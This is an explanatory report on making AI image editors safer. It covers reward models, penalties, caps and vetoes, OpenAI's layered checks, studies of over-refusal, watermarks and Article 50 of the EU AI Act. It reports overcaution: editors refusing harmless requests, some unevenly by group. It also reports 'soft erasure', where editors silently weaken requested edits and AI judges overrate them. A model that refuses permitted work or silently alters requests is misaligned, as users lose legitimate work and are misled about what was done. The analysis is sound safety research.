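The verifier in *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* breaks each request into separate checks on what the edit should keep, what it should change and whether the picture is technically sound. *CheckDistill* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has an AI model write a checklist for each photograph and instruction. In its illustrated example, the checklist marks an edit down for leaving a count of likes unchanged and failing to delete a comment. Making those changes could easily mislead people, but the checklist has nowhere to record that. The template restricts the judge to visible evidence and doesn't let it add criteria, so consent, which isn't visible in a picture, can't affect the score.

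| Scoring guide | What the judge rates | Scale | Nearest thing to protection for the depicted person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Following the instruction; visual quality | 1 to 4 on each | No changes beyond the instruction |
| Xu and colleagues | Perceptual quality; following the instruction; preserving attributes | Rankings, plus ratings on a five-point scale | The person's identity survives the edit |
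| Li and colleagues | Following the instruction, realism and looks together | 0 to 5 | None in the general scale |
| *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* | Following the instruction; overall quality | Better, worse or same | The verifier checks what should stay the same |
| Cai and colleagues | Following the instruction; preserving attributes; preserving context; perceptual quality | 0 to 9 on each | Attributes and surroundings outside the request stay the same |

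Like EditReward and HP-Edit, the other three guides don't cover consent or deception. Any protection the depicted person gets is against changes the user didn't ask for, but the colleague and Levy Armstrong needed protection against edits that a user requested.

### Precautions outside the score

Wu and colleagues acknowledge in an ethics statement that better editors can help people make deepfakes and fraudulent documents. Their precautions are separate from the score. They built the collection from public test sets, removed personal information and sensitive content, and chose a licence that forbids commercial use. They also encourage other developers to use watermarks and track where pictures come from.

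Filtering keeps fake nudes out of the training data, which spares the annotators and anyone the pictures might depict. But the data then contain no example of a judge rejecting one. If a developer later used the reward model to score a fake nude, the model would have to extrapolate from ordinary edits, which get high scores for doing what the user asked.

The licence might deter a company that wants to sell an undressing service, but it is irrelevant to a man who undresses a colleague in a photo out of spite, because he isn't doing it for money. Wu and colleagues add that their reward model "does not follow harmful or malicious instructions". This is true but not very reassuring, because a reward model only scores how well an editor carried out its instructions.

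### A worked example of a harmful request

Preference training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If edit A has the score rA and edit B has the score rB, the probability that a judge prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Xu and colleagues use this formula to train their reward model on pairs, and EditReward uses a variant that allows for uncertainty.

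The campaign volunteer wants a half-empty square filled with supporters. Suppose a realistic crowd scores 3.6 and a toned-down edit with an obviously drawn crowd scores 1.2 (both numbers are invented). The realistic crowd leads by 2.4, so it wins about 92% of the time.

Now suppose the developer also scores harm to third parties, giving the realistic crowd a 4 and the drawn one a 0. If the developer multiplies this harm score by a weight w and subtracts the result, the realistic crowd's total becomes 3.6 − 4w. At w = 0.3 it still wins 77% of the time. The two edits tie at w = 0.6. At w = 1 the realistic crowd's total is −0.4, and it wins only about 17% of the time.

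These percentages describe what judges would choose, and training can push an editor further than that. The standard method rewards a high score but penalises the editor for moving away from its original behaviour. The smaller the penalty, the more often the editor makes the higher-scoring edit. If it starts out equally likely to make either edit, a penalty of 1 reproduces the 92%, and a penalty of 0.5 raises it to more than 99%. The tie at 0.6 therefore matters more than the exact percentages, because training teaches the editor to fake the crowd at any weight below 0.6 and to draw it at any weight above.

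### A weighted penalty

Subtracting a weighted penalty, as in the example, is the simplest limit. It requires a penalty score for every edit, and somebody has to choose the weight. It fits the view that an editor should serve its user, because the editor still aims to give the user what they want, and harm to others only lowers an edit's score.

A fixed weight can become too low as the editor improves. If a better editor makes the crowd convincing enough to raise the score for complying from 3.6 to 5.6, the realistic crowd wins about 60% of the time even at w = 1. The developer has to keep raising the weight to maintain the same limit.

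A crude penalty can also ruin the pictures. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards for teaching Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older text-to-image model, not to produce nudity. One reversed the usual score, so that a picture lost points for matching an unsafe request. Another rewarded matches with safe descriptions and subtracted a fixed number of points whenever a second AI model classified the picture as unsafe.

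Their own method relies on a model that places pictures and descriptions in a shared mathematical space, where a picture of a dog lies near the word "dog". They averaged the positions of safe descriptions and of unsafe ones, then subtracted the unsafe average from the safe one to get a direction that leads from unsafe to safe. When a request was unsafe, they shifted its position in that direction and rewarded the image model for pictures that matched the new position, and so for making a safe version of what was requested.

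| Reward used by Kumar and colleagues | Average unsafe score | Distance from real pictures (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.99 | 91 |
| Usual score reversed | 0.018 | 167 |
| Safe matches rewarded, with a fixed penalty | 0.151 | 103 |
| Unsafe requests shifted towards safe ones | 0.002 | 99 |

Lower is better in both columns. FID compares the statistics of a set of generated pictures with those of real ones. Reversing the score removed nearly all the nudity but made the pictures much worse. Shifting the requests removed more nudity than reversing the score did, and it reduced picture quality only slightly.

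On a wider test of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce offensive pictures, the share of inappropriate results fell from 48.9% to 18.1%. Accuracy at composing a scene from a description rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, partly because the training included similar descriptions. FID on everyday scenes worsened from 37 to 52, which Kumar and colleagues attribute mainly to training on pictures the model had generated itself.

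These results are better than usual. *SafeText* (2025) reports that earlier safety training significantly degraded pictures for harmless requests, because developers can't easily change how a model draws unsafe things without changing how it draws everything else. The paper proposes modifying only the part of the model that reads the request, not the part that draws the picture.

The experiment by Kumar et al. is encouraging about the tradeoffs of safety training, but it didn't involve editing anyone's photograph, and nudity is a poor measure of the harm in the colleague's case. A detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, but more than half were feet, bellies and armpits, which appear in most family beach photos. The colleague's picture is wrong because the colleague never agreed to it, and a nudity detector can't measure consent.

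### A cap on expected harm

A developer can set a limit on average harm and let training find how heavily to penalise harm, instead of fixing that penalty in advance. Dai and colleagues did this for chatbots in 2024 with Safe RLHF, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) summarises. The developer trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Training then aims to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harm at or below the limit, d.

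It enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a number written λ, which works like the weight w but changes as training goes on. The editor learns to maximise the average of:

r − λ(c − d)

Here r is the helpfulness score and c is the cost. λ rises when the average cost is above d, so harm is penalized more heavily, and falls when the average cost is below d, though never below zero.

In the rally example, suppose the limit is an average cost of 1. A realistic crowd has a cost of 4 and a drawn one has a cost of 0, so the editor may produce the realistic crowd for at most one in four such requests. With the same scores as before, λ would settle at about 0.87. If a better editor raised the score for complying to 5.6, λ would rise to about 1.37 and keep the share at one in four, whereas a fixed penalty would not adjust.

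But one volunteer in four still gets a fake crowd. If the request were to undress a colleague, keeping the average within the limit would do little for the victim. A cap on the average over all requests is weaker still. If one request in a hundred resembles the volunteer's and the editor complies every time, the average cost is only 0.04, so a limit of 1 has no effect.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026) avoids this dilution in training models that answer questions about pictures. It caps how much real help the model gives with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, with a separate multiplier for each cap. The scoring model assesses only whether an answer helps or refuses. It does not assess whether the request was harmful, because models that do so flag too many harmless requests and would push training towards refusing everything.

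This method limits both the harm to others and what users lose through over-refusal, which brings it close to the view that everyone affected should be able to accept the rules. However, both limits apply to averages, so they don't protect any one person from the worst treatment. Somebody also has to sort the training requests into harmful and harmless beforehand.

Adding a cap takes more data and computing than ordinary preference training. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), Safe RLHF needs a second set of comparisons that mark the less safe of two answers, and it requires training a helpfulness model, a harm model and the final model. An image-editing developer would have to collect the safety comparisons, since the datasets described above contain only ordinary preference comparisons.

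Researchers have started applying the technique to images. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that take both images and text. *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* (2024) used multipliers to train diffusion models, the type behind most image editors, but required retraining the network whenever the multipliers changed. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) trains a single network that works across a range of multipliers, which should make caps more practical. Anyone using either diffusion method to protect third parties would still have to supply the measure of harm.

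Multipliers can also swing back and forth during training instead of settling, according to *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026). *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two stricter versions of the cap. One requires high confidence that the model meets its limit. The other constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, which would suit fake nudes better because the danger there comes from rare but terrible results.

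### A veto

A veto rules out certain edits however much the user would gain from them. In training, a developer can impose one by giving every forbidden edit a score far below that of any permitted edit. If a realistic nude of an identifiable colleague always scores −10 and a harmless alternative scores 1.2, the nude wins about one comparison in 73,000. Making the nude more convincing doesn't raise its chances, because the −10 replaces the user's score.

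Reward models already contain similar limits for the user's benefit. In Cai et al.'s template, an edit that scores 3 or less for following the instruction can't score above 4 out of 9 overall, however good it looks. Cai et al. and Xu et al. also multiply scores together, so a zero for visual quality makes the total zero. A developer could include a score for third parties' interests in the same way, so that a zero for those interests would also make the total zero.

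A veto best expresses the consent view, which lets a person refuse any use of their face. A newsroom's flat ban on removing objects acts as a veto on the audience's behalf. A veto needs less information than a penalty or a cap because nobody has to say exactly how bad each edit is, but it does need a clear rule and a reliable way to tell whether an edit breaks it. A ban on sexual edits of identifiable people is fairly easy to state, but a ban on any edit the person would object to is harder because the scorer would have to know the person.

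Developers can also try to remove a model's ability to draw a forbidden subject, an approach called concept erasure that *Editing on the Generative Manifold* suggests. Erasure is rarely complete, and it can damage the model's other abilities. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, the erasure method RECE cut the number of detected body parts from 646 to 66, but accuracy at composing scenes fell from 42.1% to 38.4%. Another method, EraseDiff, raised FID from 37 to 308, which means it badly degraded ordinary pictures too. Erasing nudity also denies it to art teachers and medical illustrators, who have good reasons to want it.

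A narrow ban may do little about neighbouring harms. Kumar and colleagues trained one version of their model only to avoid unsafe examples, without any safe ones to aim for. It left just 15 detected body parts, compared with 31 for the main version, but 33.4% of its pictures were inappropriate in some other way or in the same way by a broader measure, compared with 18.1%. (The paper's abstract quotes the 15 and the 18.1% together, although they come from different versions.)

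Training also does not produce a true veto. At a success rate of one in 73,000, about 14 of every million attempts to undress somebody would still succeed, and users can try again as often as they like. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* contrasts multipliers, which maintain safety on average, with hard constraints, which aim to maintain it in every situation. For an image editor, hard constraints would mean adding checks outside the model that can block a finished picture.

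### Scores from people who imagine being affected

A penalty or a cap requires a measure of harm, and the obvious people to ask are those who might be harmed. A developer could recruit judges to imagine being the person in the photograph and rate how much they would mind the edit. Other judges could answer as members of the audience. None of the datasets described above includes such ratings, so this proposal is still untested.

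Annotators now see the original photograph next to the edit, so the edit can't deceive them. A developer could instead have judges stand in for the audience by showing them only the edited picture, asking them what happened, and comparing their answers with those of people who saw the original. If people who see the original photograph of a rally guess that 300 supporters came, and people who see the edit guess 3,000, the edit is deceptive and the gap measures by how much. The experiment with the doctored Tiananmen photograph used much the same method.

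A developer could apply a weak form of the consent view, close to de Ruiter's standard of probable disapproval, by collecting ratings from people who imagine being depicted. To apply the view that puts the audience first, the developer could collect ratings from a stand-in audience. Collecting both, alongside ordinary ratings from users, would provide most of what the fourth view requires, but the developer would still have to combine them without letting the mild pleasure of many users outweigh one person's humiliation.

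EditReward's annotators scored about 67,000 edits, and adding one more mark for each looks manageable. But Wu and colleagues removed sensitive content, for which the extra mark would matter most. To collect those marks, a developer would have to make degrading pictures and show them to people. Using AI-generated faces would avoid humiliating real people, but judges may object less when the person shown doesn't exist.

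The judges may also guess wrong. Someone with unblemished skin could easily think smoothing Rhiannon Morgan's face was a kindness. Normal quality control would make this worse. Xu and colleagues discard ratings more than two standard deviations from the average and drop any annotator who gives too many of them. That is sensible when an annotator has misread an instruction, but on a panel about humiliation it could remove the few people who know from experience what such an edit feels like. The developer would need to recruit those people deliberately and keep their ratings even when nobody else agrees.

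## Whether an editor can tell a harmful request from a harmless one

Ratings of harm only help if a developer can apply them to requests that nobody has rated. Every limit the four views propose, whether a ban on undressing people, a consent rule or a rule against deception, also needs software that can recognise when it applies. Software that does this well could protect depicted people and audiences with little inconvenience to users, but an inaccurate filter mostly obstructs honest people, which is a reason to let the editor serve the user and leave misuse to the courts.

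### What software can and can't see

The editor receives a photograph and an instruction. Software can check them for nudity, famous faces, people's apparent ages and the change the user wants. But it can't determine from them whether the person pictured consented, what the user wants the picture for or who will see it.

Even visible features are hard to judge. In OpenAI's 2025 test, the age-estimation software correctly classified 97% of the realistic photographs of children but only 78% of the photographs of adults.

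OpenAI's likeness rule depends on things that are even harder to see, because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented, and whether viewers are fooled depends partly on the caption and where the picture appears. OpenAI can include the rule in its terms, but its software can't reliably detect when somebody is breaking it.

This hardly matters for the family on the beach, because removing the strangers hurts nobody, whether the woman wants the picture for her wall or for Instagram.

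The request to undress a colleague in a photo could in principle be harmless, since people do sometimes consent to such pictures. But the user is openly asking for a realistic nude of a real person, and the provider can refuse on that basis alone. Refusing also turns away the few users who have permission, but they lose little.

A request to add a crowd to an image of a political rally is much harder to judge. Software may detect the kind of edit, but it can't tell whether the user is a propagandist, a film designer or a volunteer planning the seating.

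### OpenAI's checks on ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes four checks. First, a language model compares the user's words with OpenAI's policies and can refuse before any drawing starts. If the request passes, software examines the uploaded photograph. It then checks the photograph and the request together for malicious edits. Finally, it examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

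Checking the photograph and the request together is especially useful for editing, because each can look harmless on its own. "Add tears to her face" is a reasonable instruction for a film still but a damaging one for the arrest photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong. OpenAI didn't list this joint check in April, when it released the previous version.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports a test of two checks, one on requests and one on pictures. OpenAI wrote requests designed to produce forbidden pictures, and an AI grader judged that 685 of the 3,112 resulting pictures broke the rules. The picture check caught 87% of those 685, and the request check caught 77%. Together they caught 96%, so checking the request added fairly little to checking the picture.

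In September, OpenAI again used requests designed to produce forbidden pictures and measured how often such a picture reached the user. It compared two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with the previous version.

| Unsafe pictures shown to the user | Sunburst | Flare | Previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
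| Other | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

None of these improvements is statistically significant, so the new models may be no safer than the old one.

The sexual and political rates are low for different reasons. When testers asked Sunburst for sexual pictures, the checks blocked 89.1% of the attempts, and 10.4% produced a picture that counted as safe. For political requests, the checks blocked 9.2%, and 90.4% produced a safe picture. The model may usually have drawn something harmless, but a grader could also easily miss political harm, because a realistic photograph of a packed square looks innocent unless someone compares it with the half-empty original. The low political rate is therefore less reassuring than the sexual one.

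The "other" category includes fabricated or compromising pictures of real people, which might cover the altered photograph of Levy Armstrong. It also includes religious figures and attempts to trick the safeguards, so its higher rate is hard to interpret.

OpenAI warns that these requests were deliberately difficult and that the rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so the 1.09% rate shouldn't be applied to the 3 billion images people make each week. The card also doesn't report how often the checks wrongly refused harmless requests, and a system that refused everything would get the best possible score in the table, zero.

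In 2025, OpenAI published rates for both unsafe results and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Its chatbot could refuse a request before the separate checks on requests and pictures ran. On difficult requests from outside testers, adding the chatbot's refusals to those checks cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. On requests meant to resemble real use, over-refusal was 0.7%, and 6.8% of results were unsafe.

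### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose an editor receives a million requests to edit images of real people, and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are harmful. Suppose also that a filter catches 98% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 2% of the rest. It stops 4,900 harmful requests and misses 100, but it also stops 19,900 of the 995,000 harmless ones. About four out of five refusals are therefore of harmless requests.

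These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that 0.5% of requests are harmful. If 5% were harmful, the same filter would be right in 72% of its refusals.

A provider can usually make a filter stricter or looser. Suppose that a looser setting would catch 90% of harmful requests and wrongly stop 0.5% of the rest:

| | Strict setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 4,900 | 4,500 |
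| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless requests stopped | 19,900 | 4,975 |

The strict setting stops 400 more harmful requests but also 14,925 more harmless ones, or about 37 harmless requests for each harmful one. If we simply add up gains and losses, it is the better choice when a typical harmful edit does more than about 37 times as much damage as a needless refusal.

Someone who puts the user first will probably prefer the looser setting. Most of the 19,900 people wanted something like better light on a face, and the company has treated them as suspects. The law can deal with the people responsible for the extra 400 harmful edits.

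Someone who puts consent first will accept disappointing 37 users to spare one person a fake nude. But if, on this view, an edit is harmful whenever the depicted person would mind it, the share of harmful requests is probably well above 0.5%. Many of the additional cases would be like Rhiannon Morgan's smoothed skin, which a filter can't recognise as harmful without knowing what Morgan wants.

Counting edits makes less sense as a measure of harm to audiences. A missed picture of a packed square might never leave the volunteer's phone, or it might mislead a million voters. People who put the audience first therefore have reason to worry even about a very low miss rate.

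Rules acceptable to everyone would probably filter some harms more strictly than others. Users could hardly object to a strict filter on sexual edits of real people, because a single miss can seriously harm the victim, but they could reasonably object to losing 37 ordinary edits to prevent one mildly unflattering portrait. Needless refusals are a small complaint if they happen to anyone about once in 50 tries, but a larger one if they keep happening to the same people.

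### How often image models refuse harmless requests

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five text-to-image systems on harmless requests that sound risky, such as one for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. On average, Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused 2.0% of the requests. DALL·E 3 refused 51.7% through ChatGPT, but only 18.5% when developers connected to it directly. The underlying model was the same, so much of ChatGPT's caution was probably OpenAI's choice.

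The systems that handled harmful requests more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both put the systems in exactly the same order. For requests about illegal activities, two of the systems refused the harmless versions more often than the harmful ones. In one pair of requests, a system refused to produce a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted a realistic version of the same scene.

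Those systems are now old, and none of the requests involved editing a photograph. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested image editors, although the Google and OpenAI models it used are also older than ChatGPT Images 2.5. It paired each of 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, with nine instructions. Some instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Others reduced a risk, for example by blurring private details, and the rest asked for something unsafe.

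Google's editor blocked 14.0% of the harmless edits and OpenAI's blocked 11.5%. On 200 ordinary photographs with no risky theme, the rates fell to 3.6% and 0.7%, so the invented figure of 2% is plausible for such photographs. The invented 98% looks high, since the two editors blocked only 87.1% and 81.6% of the unsafe instructions.

When the uploaded picture was unsafe, both editors also blocked about a fifth of the attempts to blur or hide something in it. Someone trying to make a humiliating picture of themselves less revealing could therefore get a refusal because of what they wanted to hide.

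The wording of the instruction mattered much more than the picture. OpenAI's editor complied with unsafe instructions 18.5% of the time when the picture was safe and 18.3% of the time when it was unsafe. It always refused one unsafe instruction but complied with another a third of the time, although a separate moderation tool had rated the two equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that the editor was reacting to particular words, such as "inappropriate".

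Sexual pictures were the main exception. OpenAI's editor allowed 60.4% of edits to safe sexual pictures but only 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones, probably because developers have been improving nudity detectors for more than a decade. It allowed 70.4% of edits to unsafe political pictures, while Google's allowed 34.8%. In the invented cases, software has a good chance of detecting what is wrong with the colleague's picture, but whether it stops the rally picture may depend on which company's editor the volunteer uses.

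### Whose requests get refused

*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested two editors by asking them to make 1,002 AI-generated faces look, for example, Hispanic and gay or White and straight. OpenAI's editor still refused 17% to 30% of requests after five tries, depending on the set of faces, while Google's refused almost none. OpenAI's editor refused requests to make a face look gay more often than straight, and Asian or Hispanic more often than Black or White. It sometimes refused a request and then granted an identical one.

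It is hard to defend refusing to make a "gay" version of an image while agreeing to make a "straight" one. A gay user who gets that refusal receives much the same insult that Joanne Jang described in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Refusing both requests might be defensible, because the editors seem to have relied on stereotypes when they complied. Other software could tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones more than 80% of the time.

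Blocked requests can also be concentrated in one category, even when few are blocked overall. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent 8,960 everyday requests to each of three systems, most of them set in particular countries and written in local languages. DALL·E 3 blocked 152, OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-1.5 blocked 105 and Google's Imagen 4 blocked none. These rates are all below 2%, but the blocked requests were disproportionately political ones about non-Western or authoritarian countries, where people may have the most need to criticise their governments.

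Filters can also protect some groups less than others. An image model should refuse every request for a "seductive" picture of a girl, but *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports some evidence that Meta's model was less likely to refuse when the girl was Black than when she was White or Asian.

A harmless request can still lead to a harmful edit. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, asked three image editors to show people in various jobs and situations. AI judges found lighter skin in 72% to 75% of the edits to portraits of Indian and Black people, compared with 44% for White people. Human raters also saw a difference between White and non-White portraits. The requests did not mention skin colour, so checking them would not have prevented the lightening.

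### Responses short of refusal

When a filter can't clearly classify a request as harmful or harmless, the editor has options between refusing and complying. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of text chatbots, distinguishes five responses: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to something else, partial compliance and full compliance.

Explaining a refusal is the easiest improvement. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people viewed refusals less negatively when the AI explained them. The number of refusals made no clear difference overall. An explanation also helps a user with a harmless purpose rephrase the request.

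The editor could instead ask a question, as OpenAI did when it made Sora users declare that they had consent. If someone typed "make this person normal", the instruction from the BBC Wales trial, the editor could ask "What would you like me to change?" A user who only wanted to fix a colour cast could then say so, and anyone else would have to explain what they meant by "normal".

Asking users questions works well only if they answer honestly. Suppose the strict filter in the earlier example asked a question instead of refusing, 90% of users with harmless requests answered and continued, and half of those with harmful requests lied. The number of harmless edits lost would fall from 19,900 to 1,990, but another 2,450 harmful edits would go through. That might be a good trade for retouched skin, but it would be terrible for fake nudes.

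Another option is a milder edit. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn forbidden requests into acceptable pictures. On the deliberately difficult requests from April, 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules before the checks, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. After the checks, the two modes were about equally safe, at 99.2% and 99.1%. But the checks caught rule-breaking pictures in 5.8% of attempts in thinking mode and 21.1% in ordinary mode, so more people got a picture they could use with thinking mode. *SafeEditor* (2025) similarly reports that repairing unsafe pictures after generation led to less over-refusal than filtering requests or results.

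An editor that rewords or softens a request may give the user something they didn't ask for. When Cheng and colleagues had an AI model reword harmless requests about illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusals fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the new versions kept the original meaning. Seo and colleagues call it "soft erasure" when an editor silently weakens or leaves out a requested edit. In one example, they asked for a respectful picture of someone as a wheelchair user, and the editor returned the portrait unchanged. A wheelchair user who got that result might reasonably take offence. AI judges also rated the edits as more successful than human raters did, so automatic tests may miss the problem. A provider that softens an edit should therefore tell the user what it changed.

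For the rally, the best option is to make the result plainly unrealistic, as OpenAI already does with scenes of election interference, because the provider then doesn't need to know the volunteer's purpose. But the film designer can't use a cartoon in a realistic film and may have to use other software.

None of this helps the colleague much. A cartoon nude could still humiliate them, the man could lie if the editor asked him a question, and the colleague could reasonably object to any milder version that still sexualised them. The editor should refuse that request and explain why.

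## Whether labels protect audiences and the people depicted

A provider that can't tell the film designer from the propagandist could give both of them the packed square, labeled as altered by AI. This option appeals to anyone who thinks an editor should serve its user, because users get the picture they asked for and nobody has to guess what it is for. The label protects viewers only if it is still attached when they see the picture and it changes what they believe. Even a perfect label does nothing about harm that doesn't depend on viewers believing the picture is real.

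### Signed records and hidden watermarks

One technique attaches a record to the picture's file. The record follows a standard called C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it, and companies usually call it Content Credentials. When an editor finishes a picture, it records which tool made the picture and when, sometimes with a history of earlier edits, and the provider signs this record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has tampered with the record. A camera can sign a genuine photograph in the same way, so Content Credentials can also help to show that a picture is real.

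The record is stored alongside the pixels, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without the record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that uploading a picture, resizing it or changing its file format can also remove the record. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) notes that platforms that don't support the standard may strip it too.

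A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID changes the pixels in ways that people can't see but a detector can recognise, and these changes can survive a screenshot. But a watermark carries much less information than a signed record.

OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials, a record of an image's origin, to its images in 2024. It added the SynthID watermark in May 2026 because the two tend to fail in different circumstances. The record gives more detail, but the watermark can still connect a picture to OpenAI's tools after the record is gone. ChatGPT Images 2.5 still uses both, and anyone can upload a picture to OpenAI's public checker to look for them.

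| | Content Credentials | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In a record attached to the file | In the pixels |
| What usually destroys it | Screenshots, file conversion, uploads | Heavier damage to the picture, such as strong compression or cropping |
| What it proves if a checker finds it | The named company signed this record, and nobody has altered it since | A tool that uses this watermark made or changed the picture |
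| What it proves if a checker finds nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, says its checker might find nothing in an AI picture because somebody removed the record and damaged the watermark, or because the picture came from an older model or another company's editor. A picture with a clean result could also be an ordinary Photoshop fake. A clean result therefore wouldn't have helped the Philippine photographers accused of fabricating their holiday pictures. Signed records from their cameras might have helped, but if viewers came to expect those, a bystander with an ordinary phone would look less trustworthy.

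A watermark also proves less than people may assume. The woman's beach photograph and the volunteer's packed square would carry the same watermark, since both came from the same editor. Someone could run a genuine but embarrassing photograph through ChatGPT, ask for slightly better light, and cite the watermark as evidence that the whole scene is fake.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on pictures that their systems generate or manipulate, and to give people a way to check for it. "Deployers", meaning people and organisations that use an AI system for more than purely personal purposes, must visibly disclose deepfakes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because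 viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools.

The Act's definition of a deepfake covers places and events as well as people, and it doesn't require intent to deceive. If the volunteer is working for the campaign, the campaign would have to disclose that AI filled the square.

A man who edits a photo to undress his colleague does not have to label it, because he is acting privately. The same exemption seems to cover a voter who makes a fake crowd photo at home. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, Garina (2026) read the draft guidelines as possibly requiring individuals to label deepfakes on matters of public interest that they shared publicly. But the final version exempts people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The provider still has to mark such pictures, so a fact-checker may be able to trace one to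 an AI tool, but nobody has to tell the people who see it on social media that it was made with AI.

The rules are more lenient for satire, allowing a deployer to disclose a deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work, but only if the work is "evidently" satirical. The European Commission reads that word strictly and excludes anything whose nature might be unclear to the audience. David Bendels's altered picture of Nancy Faeser would probably not qualify, because two courts disagreed about how people would understand it. Under current rules, a media outlet that made such a picture with AI would need an ordinary, conspicuous label.

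Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, but deployers got no extension. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces the December deadline to a compromise in the last stage of negotiations. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

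### Small edits that reverse a picture's meaning

Article 50 exempts providers from marking standard edits and changes that don't substantially alter the original or its meaning. The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Its examples of exempt edits include minor cropping, small colour corrections, removing red-eye and blurring faces. Providers must mark edits that substantially modify a face, and edits that remove or insert people if this changes the picture's meaning.

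The number of pixels changed is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit needs a mark. Colourising a black-and-white photograph can change every pixel, but it is on the exempt list. Replacing "We remember" on Faeser's sheet of paper changes very few, but it needs a mark because it reverses the message she appears to be endorsing.

That case is easy because the new meaning is written on the paper. Cases are harder when the meaning depends on something outside the picture. Suppose a minister denies having met a certain businessman, and a photograph shows the businessman two tables away at a private dinner. To the editor, a request to remove him looks like a request to remove a stranger from a beach, because nothing in the photograph or the instruction shows that he matters. The guidelines give removing a passer-by as an example of a background change that may be too insignificant to create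 a deepfake.

Ordinary techniques can mislead too. The volunteer could crop out the empty half of the square. Cropping adds nothing to the image, but the guidelines exempt only "minor" cropping, and under them an edit goes beyond standard editing if it materially affects meaning. An AI tool that made this crop should probably mark it, but the software would first have to detect that the empty half was important to the picture's meaning.

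The smoothing of Rhiannon Morgan's skin may or may not require a mark under the guidelines. They list "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" among the changes that may be too minor to make a deepfake, but they require a mark when an editor substantially modifies a face or alters someone's skin colour. Many people would consider removing some redness cosmetic, though Morgan clearly would not.

Garina expects the legal limits of ordinary editing to stay uncertain until regulators start enforcing the rules. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle where those limits lie.

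A provider can avoid the problem by marking every picture, since the exemption allows unmarked edits but doesn't require them. This is sensible for a hidden mark that a fact-checker can look up, but less so if platforms turn every hidden mark into a visible label, because viewers would see the same warning on a brightened holiday photo and a picture of an invented crowd.

### The Code of Practice

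The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, gives companies a standard way to comply. Signing is voluntary. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one of its two sections. The Commission names OpenAI, Google and Meta among those that signed the section for providers.

According to another law firm's analysis, Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the Code in practice requires at least two layers of machine-readable marking for pictures. Any metadata must carry a digital signature and a time stamp. OpenAI's pairing of a signed record with a watermark fits these requirements well. Providers must also offer a way to check for their marks, and most must offer it for free.

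The most useful requirement has yet to take effect. By 2 February 2027, providers that have signed must make their watermark detectors work together. OpenAI's checker finds only OpenAI's marks, so someone suspicious of a picture may have to try one company's checker after another. Providers could build a common interface that passes each query to the right detector, put a readable signpost in the picture that names the detector to use, run a shared detector, or find another solution that works about as well.

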